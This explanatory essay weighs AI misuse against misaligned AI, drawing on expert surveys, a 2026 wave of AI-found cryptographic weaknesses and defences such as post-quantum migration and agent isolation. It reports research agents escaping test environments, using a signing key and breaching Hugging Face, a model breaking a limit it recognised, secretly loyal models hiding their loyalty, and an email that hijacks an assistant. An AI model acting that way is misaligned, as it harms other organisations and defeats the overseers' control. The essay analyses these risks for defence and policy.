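Each company does better by skipping the tests. Skipping gains it $2 billion if its rival tests, and avoids a $2 billion loss if its rival skips them too. So both skip the tests, and their sales are the same as if both had done them, but their models are less safe. The figures are invented, but the incentive would be the same with smaller ones. States face a similar problem with cryptographic breaks. Each may keep its discoveries secret because it expects its rivals to do the same.

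Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that races between companies or states raise both risks. They think slowing such races may be a "uniform improvement", their term for a measure that lowers one risk without raising the other. They expect social conditions to make less difference to a sudden takeover, because a system powerful enough to overcome humanity could presumably overcome human laws and institutions too.

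The three tests work poorly for a gradual takeover because they examine one decision at a time. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors had done so, until people could no longer take back control. Each organisation would have set a reasonable goal, and each system might have used means that its owner accepted, yet nobody would endorse the overall result.

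Either threat could arise without competition between AI companies. Criminals extorted hospitals before those companies began to compete, and a single developer with no rivals could still train a system badly. Slowing the race would only give people more time to solve both problems.

### The trade-off between alignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's main argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they use in much the same sense as superintelligence. They argue that a misaligned AGI would have reasons to take power from people and would be able to do so. They also argue that an aligned AGI would serve the goals of particular people, some of whom might use it to dominate everyone else. If both premises are true, humanity is in danger whether or not alignment succeeds.

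They consider two main objections to the first premise. The first is that a system might find more direct ways to reach its goal than seeking power. They reply that a capable system could do both. The second is that a system might act on a collection of habits instead of one overriding goal. They reply that habits can include seeking power, as they do in some people. They also compare a misaligned AGI to far more intelligent aliens on their way to Earth. People would have good reason to worry even without a theory of what the aliens wanted.

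The second premise has exceptions, such as an AGI that gave weight to the interests of everyone its actions could affect. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be safe enough not to seize power yet still disobey some orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore conclude that alignment does not have to increase misuse. Whether it does depends on the methods developers actually use.

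Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences to train a model, and constitutional AI replaces most of those people with another model that applies written principles. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for example by strengthening a pattern associated with honesty. All three methods give developers finer control over what a system does, and whoever controls the training can use them for harmful ends. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

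The methods can also help people who only use the finished model. Developers train models to be helpful and honest, which makes them more useful for harmful purposes unless they also learn to refuse harmful requests. For example, the spies who used Claude in 2025 had more checking to do because it made up passwords.

Making a system correctable has a similar drawback. If its overseers can replace its goals, so can anyone who takes their place. A highly autonomous AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might refuse criminals more reliably, but it would be more dangerous if its other goals were wrong.

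Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think three approaches could avoid much of the trade-off:

- Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations, including when users try to trick it. It does not give the system new goals, although it could make bad ones harder to change.
- AI control assumes that a system may be working against its overseers and tries to limit the harm it could do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this promising but hard to carry out without other drawbacks.
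- Good governance includes independent risk assessments before release and checks on the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a plausible case for the trade-off but don't estimate its size. They also rely on a comparison with systems so poorly aligned that nobody could use them for a complicated plan. Few customers would buy such a system, so in practice developers have to choose how to combine obedience with refusal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse.

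### Why the cause still matters

The best argument for keeping the distinction is that the two threats have different causes and need different remedies. If investigators found a forged update on a million phones, the manufacturer would first have to block it and replace the signature algorithm, whoever had forged it. In that respect, Nielsen is right that the danger lies in the knowledge.

Preventing the next attack requires knowing whether human misuse or the AI's own motivation caused the last one, because the remedies differ. Arrests could stop a gang that misuses an AI, but an agent that forges signatures on its own to meet deadlines would need to be retrained.

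In a mixed case, investigators can apply the three tests to each step instead of assigning the whole case to one category. With a secretly loyal model, they can look for the person who planted the loyalty and separately examine how the model hides it. According to the ICML paper, defenders have a useful starting point with such a model because its loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Auditors can check whether its answers change when a particular company, government or politician has something to gain. Emergent misalignment gives them no such clue, because the model's harmful answers may not benefit anyone.

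## How do experts rank the two threats?

Experts disagree about which threat is greater, and several of the best-known have never ranked the two. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 worried more about people misusing AI than about systems with the wrong goals. Writers who focus on human extinction tend to worry more about the systems' goals.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It gave 1,345 of them a list of eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years. The table shows the five that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

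| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsening economic inequality | 71% |

Inequality is a structural risk, and the other four mostly describe misuse. The list also included a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals, but this did not reach the top five. Even so, each scenario on the list was of substantial or extreme concern to more than 30 per cent of respondents.

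Concern reflects both likelihood and severity. A researcher might be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are almost certain to spread, and about an engineered virus because it could kill millions. AI Impacts could not tell from the answers which reason respondents had.

The survey also asked about human extinction, and the answers varied with the wording. About 1,300 respondents gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. About 660 others gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The survey had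 no matching question about extinction through misuse, and if it had, the wording alone could have produced a gap of a few points between the two threats.

Only about 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Most groups responded at similar rates, but people who worry about AI may still have been keener to answer. Forecasts also changed quickly. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

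Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Respondents answered almost three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the survey is best read as a record of opinion at the time.

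### What forecasters estimate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" about disasters that might happen by 2100. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events over a few months or years. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. The median expert on biological risk put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 per cent.

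Both groups therefore considered AI the more likely cause of extinction. But the question about AI did not distinguish between a system acting on its own goals and a person using it, so the result doesn't show that they considered misalignment a greater threat than misuse.

In 2025 the institute published a study that came closer to measuring misuse. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent without help from AI, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The 1.2-point difference is an estimate of the added risk from AI, though it includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. The study had no equivalent figure for misaligned systems.

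Bengio and colleagues compared the evidence for the two threats in their *International AI Safety Report 2026* but did not rank them. Their evidence of misuse included real attacks, while their evidence for loss of control came mainly from laboratory tests and theoretical arguments. They found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is. Their evidence predates the breaches of 2026, in which some of the worrying behaviour seen in laboratory tests occurred in real companies' networks.

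### The views of Ord, Hinton, Amodei and Bengio

The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the clearest rankings in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10, and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30.

Ord did not estimate the risk from AI misuse separately. A catastrophe caused by AI misuse could fall under engineered pandemics, other human-made risks (1 in 50) or unforeseen human-made risks (1 in 30). Those three add up to about 8.7 per cent, so unaligned AI would still rank higher even if all of those catastrophes involved AI misuse. But Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which is enough to reverse the order.

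Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, separates the threats mainly by when they arrive. In his Nobel banquet speech, he described online fraud and surveillance by authoritarian governments as present dangers, and new viruses and autonomous weapons as dangers of the near future. He called the creation of digital beings more intelligent than people a longer-term existential threat. Later that month he put the chance of AI leading to human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, but did not divide that figure between misuse and loss of control.

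Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, discusses both threats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) but does not rank them overall. Within misuse, he worries considerably more about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize or keep power than about attacks by individuals. Among attacks by individuals, he fears biological ones most. People with the skill to make a biological weapon have usually had careers and reputations to lose, and AI could give the same skill to someone with neither.

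Amodei considers misaligned systems a real danger but rejects the argument that they will almost inevitably seek power. He thinks this argument treats models as pursuing a single goal, when in practice they are stranger and less consistent. In *AI #154*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's essay disappointing in how it treated existential risk and people more worried about it than Amodei is.

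Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, thinks people have to solve both problems. In a 2024 essay he wrote that nobody knew how to make a superintelligent system behave as its developers intend. He argued that even if someone did, no political institution would be able to stop the people in charge of the system from abusing their power. He does not say which failure is more likely.

Other writers take firmer positions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider misalignment by far the greater threat, while Nielsen thinks the comparison distracts from the power that AI would give to anyone or anything using it. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan told Mounk that biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real existential risks, but that extinction caused by AI is a "made-up risk" from science fiction, about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow.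 Kaplan thus ranks human violence above machine motivation, but he was not claiming that AI misuse is the main danger.

### What cryptographers said about the 2026 discoveries

The computer scientists and cryptographers who commented on the discoveries of November and December 2026 mostly discussed whether encryption was safe. None of the comments described below ranks misuse against misalignment.

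Scott Aaronson caused the most excitement. On 25 November he wrote on his blog that he was virtually certain AI laboratories had results that would break some of the cryptography in use, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). He said several reliable sources had told him so, but he was much less sure what the results were. In a comment the day before, he had mentioned rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He later added that "a rumour is a rumour" and that he was nearly certain only of something much weaker than fast factoring.

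These posts are about what AI can discover, and Aaronson did not say whether he was more afraid of a criminal or an AI agent using the results. But in a 2022 post, *Reform AI Alignment*, he had sided with people who worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as about the AI itself, and who expect the danger from people to come much earlier.

Other researchers emphasised the benefits. Vaikuntanathan told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only surviving such attempts would make anyone trust it more. In July, Matthew Green had written that there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because standards bodies were considering many new schemes (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the case where AI undermines every hard problem cryptographers rely on, or shows that only symmetric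 cryptography can be secure. The Free Press Journal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, thought AI should help to design future standards if the lattice results held up.

The NSA described the danger as misuse when it warned about adversaries collecting encrypted data. But countering foreign spies is part of the agency's job, so the warning is weak evidence of how it would rank misaligned AI.

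Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that unexpected discoveries of this kind could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. This concern is partly about misuse, since it depends on who else could make the same discoveries. He still regards misalignment as the more basic problem and expects it to end in human extinction if developers don't solve it.

### How small changes reverse the ranking

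A rare disaster can have a higher expected harm than a common crime, as in the earlier example of forged updates. The table uses the same invented probabilities, measures harm in simple units, and adds a lower estimate for loss of control.

| Threat | Chance per year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10% | 1 unit | 0.1 |
| Loss of control, higher estimate | 0.1% | 1,000 units | 1 |
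| Loss of control, lower estimate | 0.005% | 1,000 units | 0.05 |

Loss of control is ten times as serious as misuse at the higher estimate and half as serious at the lower one. The two threats are equally serious when the chance of losing control is 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can measure such a small probability directly, so two careful people could easily disagree about which threat is greater.

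The time horizon can reverse the order too. Suppose the lower estimate is right for the next five years, while AI agents are still fairly weak, and the higher one is right after that. Over five years, misuse causes 0.5 units of expected harm and loss of control causes 0.25. Over twenty years, misuse causes 2 units and loss of control causes 15.25. A minister planning for one term and a philosopher thinking about the century could accept all these figures and rank the two threats in opposite orders.

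In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20 per cent among the worried group and about 0.1 per cent among the sceptics. When the institute asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the estimates were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Many of the sceptics apparently expected powerful AI to arrive slowly, and did not assume that it would be safe.

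Assumptions about capability matter for the same reason. Ord reached his estimate of 1 in 10 by assuming about an even chance that AI surpassing humanity would arrive this century, and about a 20 per cent chance that people would lose control of their future if it did. Someone who put the chance of its arrival at 10 per cent but otherwise agreed with him would get 2 per cent, which is below his figure for engineered pandemics. Many kinds of misuse, by contrast, require only existing models.

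The 1,000 units in the example are partly a moral judgment. Ord thinks extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born might count extinction as 50 units. Even the higher estimate would then give an expected harm of 0.05 units, and misuse would rank as the greater threat.

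The example also makes misalignment look worse relative to misuse, because it compares misalignment at its worst with an ordinary case of misuse. Misuse could also be catastrophic, for example by creating a permanent dictatorship. If that also caused 1,000 units of harm and had a 0.1 per cent chance each year, the expected harm from misuse would rise from 0.1 to 1.1, slightly more than the higher estimate for loss of control. Amodei uses similar reasoning when he worries more about powerful groups than about lone attackers.

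Finally, the ranking depends on how people count disasters that involve both threats. In *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a misaligned system that releases a biological weapon. It might do so by finding a graduate student who wants to kill everyone and needs only the right instructions. Such a disaster would involve both misuse and misalignment.

Suppose the chance of a disaster over some period is 4 per cent from misuse alone, 3 per cent from misalignment alone, and 3 per cent from a mix of the two, as in Alexander's case. Counting the mixed cases as misuse puts misuse ahead by 7 to 3, and counting them as misalignment puts misalignment ahead by 6 to 4. Counting them as both gives 7 per cent for misuse and 6 per cent for misalignment, which add up to 13 per cent when the total is 10.

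### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

Past incidents may be no better a guide than expert opinion, because people discover and report the two kinds of incident unevenly. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that a hacker had used its coding tool to extort at least 17 companies (Semafor, *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt*, 2025). Anthropic could see this because the hacker was using its product, but it could not have seen the same attack carried out with an open-weight model. Victims may not know that an attacker used AI, and some prefer not to report attacks.

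Reports of misaligned behaviour depend even more on developers, because much of it happens inside their own systems. Anthropic, for example, didn't find an April breach by its models until July. A company that checks its records carefully may look worse than a rival that never checks and so reports no incidents.

Experts also disagree about how to interpret the same incident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that many AI safety researchers see the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of alignment that will become more dangerous as agents improve, while many security specialists blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think both groups have a point. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, but that keeping control of more capable agents will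 require further research. Mowshowitz strongly favours the alignment explanation. He wrote in *AI #178* that OpenAI did need more secure test systems, but that the real problem was models willing to use methods they knew their users would reject.

What counts as one incident is just as uncertain. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. The hacker's extortion of 17 companies could count as one case of misuse or 17.

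Even with a perfect count, we would know little about the worst outcomes, because none has happened. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic loss of control is 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for four years is 99.6 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.005 per cent, the chance of avoiding one is 99.98 per cent. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore almost equally likely under both estimates, even though loss of control would rank well above misuse under the first and below it under the second.

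## Which defences work against which threat?

A government or company does not have to decide which threat is greater before acting, because some defences work against both. A phone that no longer accepts a weak signature algorithm rejects forgeries from both criminals and AI agents. Other defences, such as checking customers' identities, mainly address one threat.

The ratings in the table are rough judgements. They assume that people use each defence properly, which did not always happen in 2026.

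| Defence | Against people misusing AI | Against systems with unintended goals | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing weak algorithms | Strong | Strong | Recorded traffic, and devices that cannot change |
| Refusals, identity checks and staged release | Useful against most users, weak against skilled ones | Little | Open-weight models and developers' own agents |
| Isolation and narrow permissions for agents | Little, unless the attacker hijacks someone else's agent | Strong | Mistakes in the set-up |
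| Alignment training | Little, unless it includes refusing harmful requests | Addresses the cause, but unreliably | Unfamiliar situations |
| Protecting models and findings from theft | Strong against thieves | Some, because it also makes it harder for a system to copy itself out | Owners who misuse what they hold |
| Testing algorithms and sharing the results | Useful | Useful | Published attacks also help attackers |
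| Slowing development | Needs most laboratories to take part | Helps even at one laboratory | Rivals that continue |

### Replacing vulnerable algorithms

Once devices stop accepting a broken algorithm, the ability to forge its signatures is useless, whether the attacker is a person or an AI acting on its own. This defence works even if nobody identifies the attacker or notices the attack. For most organisations, replacing vulnerable algorithms means moving from RSA and elliptic curves to the post-quantum standards.

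*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, set the timetable for US civilian agencies. In their most important and sensitive systems, agencies must use post-quantum algorithms to agree on keys by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031. They have until 2035 to move the rest. Otto reported that a presidential order had brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, but Vought's instructions for carrying out that order are less strict.

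US national security systems have separate rules. New commercial equipment for them must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 agencies will phase out older systems that can't run those algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish the transition by 2035, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports.

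| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New equipment supports post-quantum algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Moves its own systems | 2029 |
| US national security systems | Old equipment that cannot run the new algorithms goes out of use | By 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Agree on keys with post-quantum algorithms in priority systems | End of 2030 |
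| US civilian agencies | Use post-quantum signatures in priority systems | End of 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Move the remaining systems | 2035 |
| Large UK organisations | Complete the move | 2035 |

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their critical systems before the rest. Their target is more than three years ahead of the first civilian deadline, partly because young software companies have less old equipment to replace than governments do. Other companies are hurrying too. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

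Vought's timetable puts key agreement before signatures, which makes sense if the danger is a future quantum computer. Spies can record messages today and read them later, but they cannot forge signatures until such a computer exists. An attack that AI discovers and ordinary computers can run would change the priorities, because whoever found it could forge updates immediately. An agency that kept exactly to the timetable might be open to such forgeries until the end of 2031.

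The new algorithms could also turn out to be weak. The Cryptography Incident Review Group advised organisations to choose the strongest version of the current standards that each application can support. It also urged NIST to standardise more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. One alternative signature standard, SLH-DSA, already uses hash functions instead of lattices. Its signatures can take up tens of kilobytes and are slow to produce, so it suits occasional software updates better than busy websites.

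None of this is a reason to delay migrating. In Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the computer scientist Daniele Micciancio points out that companies that stopped migrating would keep using weaker methods such as RSA.

### Hybrids and crypto-agility

A hybrid scheme uses two algorithms together, usually an old one and a new one. A browser and server agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix both into the key for their connection. An attacker who recovers only one secret cannot calculate the key. In a hybrid signature, a manufacturer signs an update with each algorithm, and the device must check both signatures. If one valid signature were enough, an attacker would only have to break the weaker algorithm.

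Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds a practical attack on elliptic curves in the next decade, and a 5 per cent chance for ML-KEM. If the two discoveries are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 per cent. These figures are invented, and assuming independence may be too optimistic, since one advance in mathematics could weaken both algorithms.

A large quantum computer would also break the elliptic-curve half, leaving the hybrid no stronger than ML-KEM alone. Combining two post-quantum algorithms with different foundations, such as lattices and error-correcting codes, would avoid this problem. Vought allows agencies to use hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Hybrids also require more code, which creates more chances for an implementation flaw.

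Crypto-agility makes it easier to respond when an algorithm fails. Vought recommends naming the algorithm in a settings file instead of fixing it in the program, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new release. Two computers should also be able to negotiate which algorithm to use. However, an attacker may interfere with the negotiation and trick both sides into choosing an old, weak algorithm, so administrators need a way to switch old algorithms off completely.

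An organisation first has to know where it uses cryptography. According to the security company QuSecure, cited by MeriTalk, changes take years partly because many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, and each needs a separate update. Flame's makers succeeded because one Microsoft service still used MD5, the kind of outdated algorithm a good inventory should find.

Agility can fail if it comes too late. When a manufacturer sends an update containing a new algorithm, the device checks that update with the old one. Someone who can already forge the old signature could send a false update first and lock the manufacturer out. Manufacturers should therefore make the update system one of the first things they move to a new algorithm, even though Vought's timetable puts signatures after key agreement.

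### Hardware that nobody can update

Migration is hardest for devices whose built-in startup checks nobody can change after the sale. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that buying such devices without post-quantum protection could "require costly hardware replacement". The agency told operators to require this protection when they buy equipment and plan to replace hardware that lacks it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that the NSA wants devices to have spare memory and processing power, because later algorithms may need more of both.

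These rules help only with new purchases. A factory that bought controllers in 2026 and expects them to last 20 years may still be using them in 2046. Vought told civilian agencies to identify systems that cannot support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and give them priority for replacement or retirement. Private owners have no such order, and many will keep equipment that still works.

An owner who cannot replace a device can still add checks outside it. For example, a factory can place its controllers behind a newer computer that verifies each update before passing it on. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told MeriTalk that when an attacker gets in, "segmentation and containment decide whether that's an incident or a catastrophe." External checks work less well for a satellite. Its owner can check commands before transmitting them, but an attacker with another transmitter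 could bypass the check.

### Limits on outside users

AI companies try to stop misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, screening questions and answers with separate filters, and checking who their customers are. They can also release a dangerous capability to a few trusted users first.

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities. On 1 September 2026 it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its safety framework, and two days later it began giving access to a limited set of organisations. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would receive the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

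A staged release gives defenders a head start, but open-weight models may follow within four to seven months.

After finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on it. They did not explain how. A filter that blocks every such attack would also block cryptographers testing an algorithm before criminals do. Earlier safeguards had already prevented Fluri and colleagues from testing two models. Checking researchers' identities could help, though a criminal might steal a researcher's account.

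Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that companies cannot practically prevent sophisticated users from misusing models. He writes that refusals and filters work modestly well on models that a company hosts, but that attackers keep finding ways around them. Skilled users can also run an open-weight model on their own computers and retrain it fairly cheaply. He therefore wants governments to concentrate on the effects of misuse, for instance by helping people verify where genuine content came from.

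His argument is strong for ordinary hacking, where open-weight models are already useful. It is weaker for cryptanalysis while the best closed models remain ahead of open-weight ones. It also concerns skilled attackers, and imperfect limits can still stop many less skilled ones. In the earlier many-actors calculation, reducing access from a million people to 10,000 cuts the yearly chance of a successful attack from 9.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because the people who got past the limits would probably be the most determined.

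### Agents inside the laboratory

Customer identity checks do not apply to an agent that a developer runs for its own research. Such an agent may run before the developer has finished its safety training or added filters. Testers also switch filters off because they cannot otherwise measure what a model can do. The most capable systems therefore often run without the protections that developers put on public versions, as they did in the breaches of July 2026.

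The December statement covers internal models, which is a useful change. But the companies intend to keep testing their models' cryptographic abilities, so some staff will need versions that are willing to look for attacks. For those versions, protection has to come from safeguards outside the model.

According to Rescorla, the best current practice is to assume that a model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. For an agent that studies signature algorithms, this could mean a computer with no internet access, passwords that expire after each task, and a signing key that works only when a person presses a button. The agent might still find a forgery, but it would have nowhere to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also intended to isolate their test agents, but mistakes in the set-up gave the agents ways to get out.

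Narrow permissions do little against a gang that runs its own agent, but they help when a criminal hijacks someone else's. Rescorla gives the example of a malicious email that makes an assistant send out its owner's private messages when it summarises the inbox. This is misuse because a person intends the harm, but the victim can limit it as they would limit harm from a misaligned assistant, by requiring approval before the assistant sends messages.

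Outsiders have little way of knowing whether laboratories follow such practices. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a short article in *Science*, Thorsten Holz notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had left their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or reproduced what happened.

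### What alignment training leaves open

Alignment training is meant to change what a system is inclined to do, so it is the most direct defence against unintended goals. It could stop the agent in the opening example, but not the criminal group that asked for a forgery.

To stop the group as well, a developer has to train the model to refuse some things that its user wants. This is also a form of alignment, but it puts the developer's intentions above the user's. It works best when a request is clearly harmful. Requests for cryptanalysis rarely are, so the developer has to rely on other safeguards, such as checking who is asking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that more obedient systems can make misuse easier.

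The training is also unreliable for its main purpose. Rescorla says that developers cannot reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that a model can recognise a limit and still break it. Developers therefore have reason to restrict a model's access even after it behaves well in a thousand tests.

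### Guarding models and findings

A thief who copies a model gets its abilities without the company's filters or monitoring, and can train away its refusals. Stronger security protects against this kind of misuse and against a misaligned system that tries to copy itself to outside computers, because the system has to get past the same controls as a human thief.

Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network can protect a model from being copied, but it can't contain a description of a cryptographic attack, because the file is too small. If a model's parameters fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying the model out would take more than eleven days, which gives the company time to notice. A 50-kilobyte description of an attack would leave in a twentieth of a second.

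A company has to limit who knows about its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their December discoveries and tightened security around their most capable models. They should probably also keep the discoveries out of later models' training data, in case a user could extract them. And they should keep the discoveries away from other agents, since the agents in July found and used a signing key inside OpenAI's systems.

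The lattice papers show how quickly a secret can escape. According to Mowshowitz's timeline, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's main paper, published a hash of its title on 29 November. A hash can't be directly reversed, but anyone can guess a title and check whether its hash matches. Someone had revealed the title by the next morning. The leak did no harm because Anthropic published the paper that evening, but the same carelessness with a practical attack could do serious harm.

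Even perfect protection against theft would not stop a company or government from misusing its own discoveries.

### The dispute over disclosure

Cryptographers want more information than AI companies have released. On 20 November, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan asked the companies to give academics their strongest models, provide enough computing time to test them, and publish unsuccessful attacks. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* quotes his warning that uncertainty "could prompt needless moves away from" cryptographic systems "that aren't actually vulnerable". Peikert also works for the Algorand Foundation, a cryptocurrency organisation that depends on people trusting its cryptography.

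A failed attack is useful evidence if readers know how hard someone tried. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an algorithm has a serious weakness. If a search would find such a weakness half the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 5.3 per cent. If the search would find it only one time in twenty, failure lowers the chance only to 9.5 per cent. This is why the review group, which includes Peikert, asked companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each.

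Publishing failed attacks can also help attackers. If a company lists nineteen algorithms that resisted its models and leaves out a twentieth, attackers will know to examine the twentieth. The companies could avoid this by reporting only on a group of algorithms that all resisted. They have already done so in a small way, by saying that their December findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

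Wider access creates security problems too. A report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, drew on workshops with 39 experts and found that developers have no standard procedures for monitoring or withdrawing outside testers' access. Testers may keep their access indefinitely, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The usual complaint, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, is that testers often receive limited access, information and time. A secure room in which academics could test a model without copying it would reduce both problems.

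Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and the two AI companies cited her article to justify their own testing, so both she and they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

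Her argument shows that a delay would be temporary, but it can still be worth having. If slower research meant that attackers found a weakness in 2032 instead of 2029, US agencies would have time to meet their 2031 deadline. Slowing research would be harmful if it held back only the researchers who report what they find, because attackers would still find the weakness in 2029.

Anthropic published its harmless lattice attack in full, but both it and OpenAI are withholding the methods behind the weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Mowshowitz quotes Elliot Glazer, who thought the lattice paper had never needed secrecy and that the weeks of waiting for it had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting for the details.

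Withholding the methods is easier to defend, because publishing them would help attackers long before most systems could change. But the secrecy has no obvious end. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, whereas some agencies have until 2035 to replace their cryptography. Until the companies publish, outsiders have to take their warnings on trust.

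MeriTalk reports that, just before the lattice papers appeared, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing from Anthropic, OpenAI and government agencies on whether AI could break encryption. Such briefings are a partial solution because they would let elected officials question the companies without informing criminals. But they would also spread the details among people whose governments might want to use them, so independent cryptographers should attend too.

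### Slowing development

Dario Amodei proposed a broader response in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed about the pace and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could check the incidents that Holz says outsiders cannot see, but they would not slow AI development by themselves.

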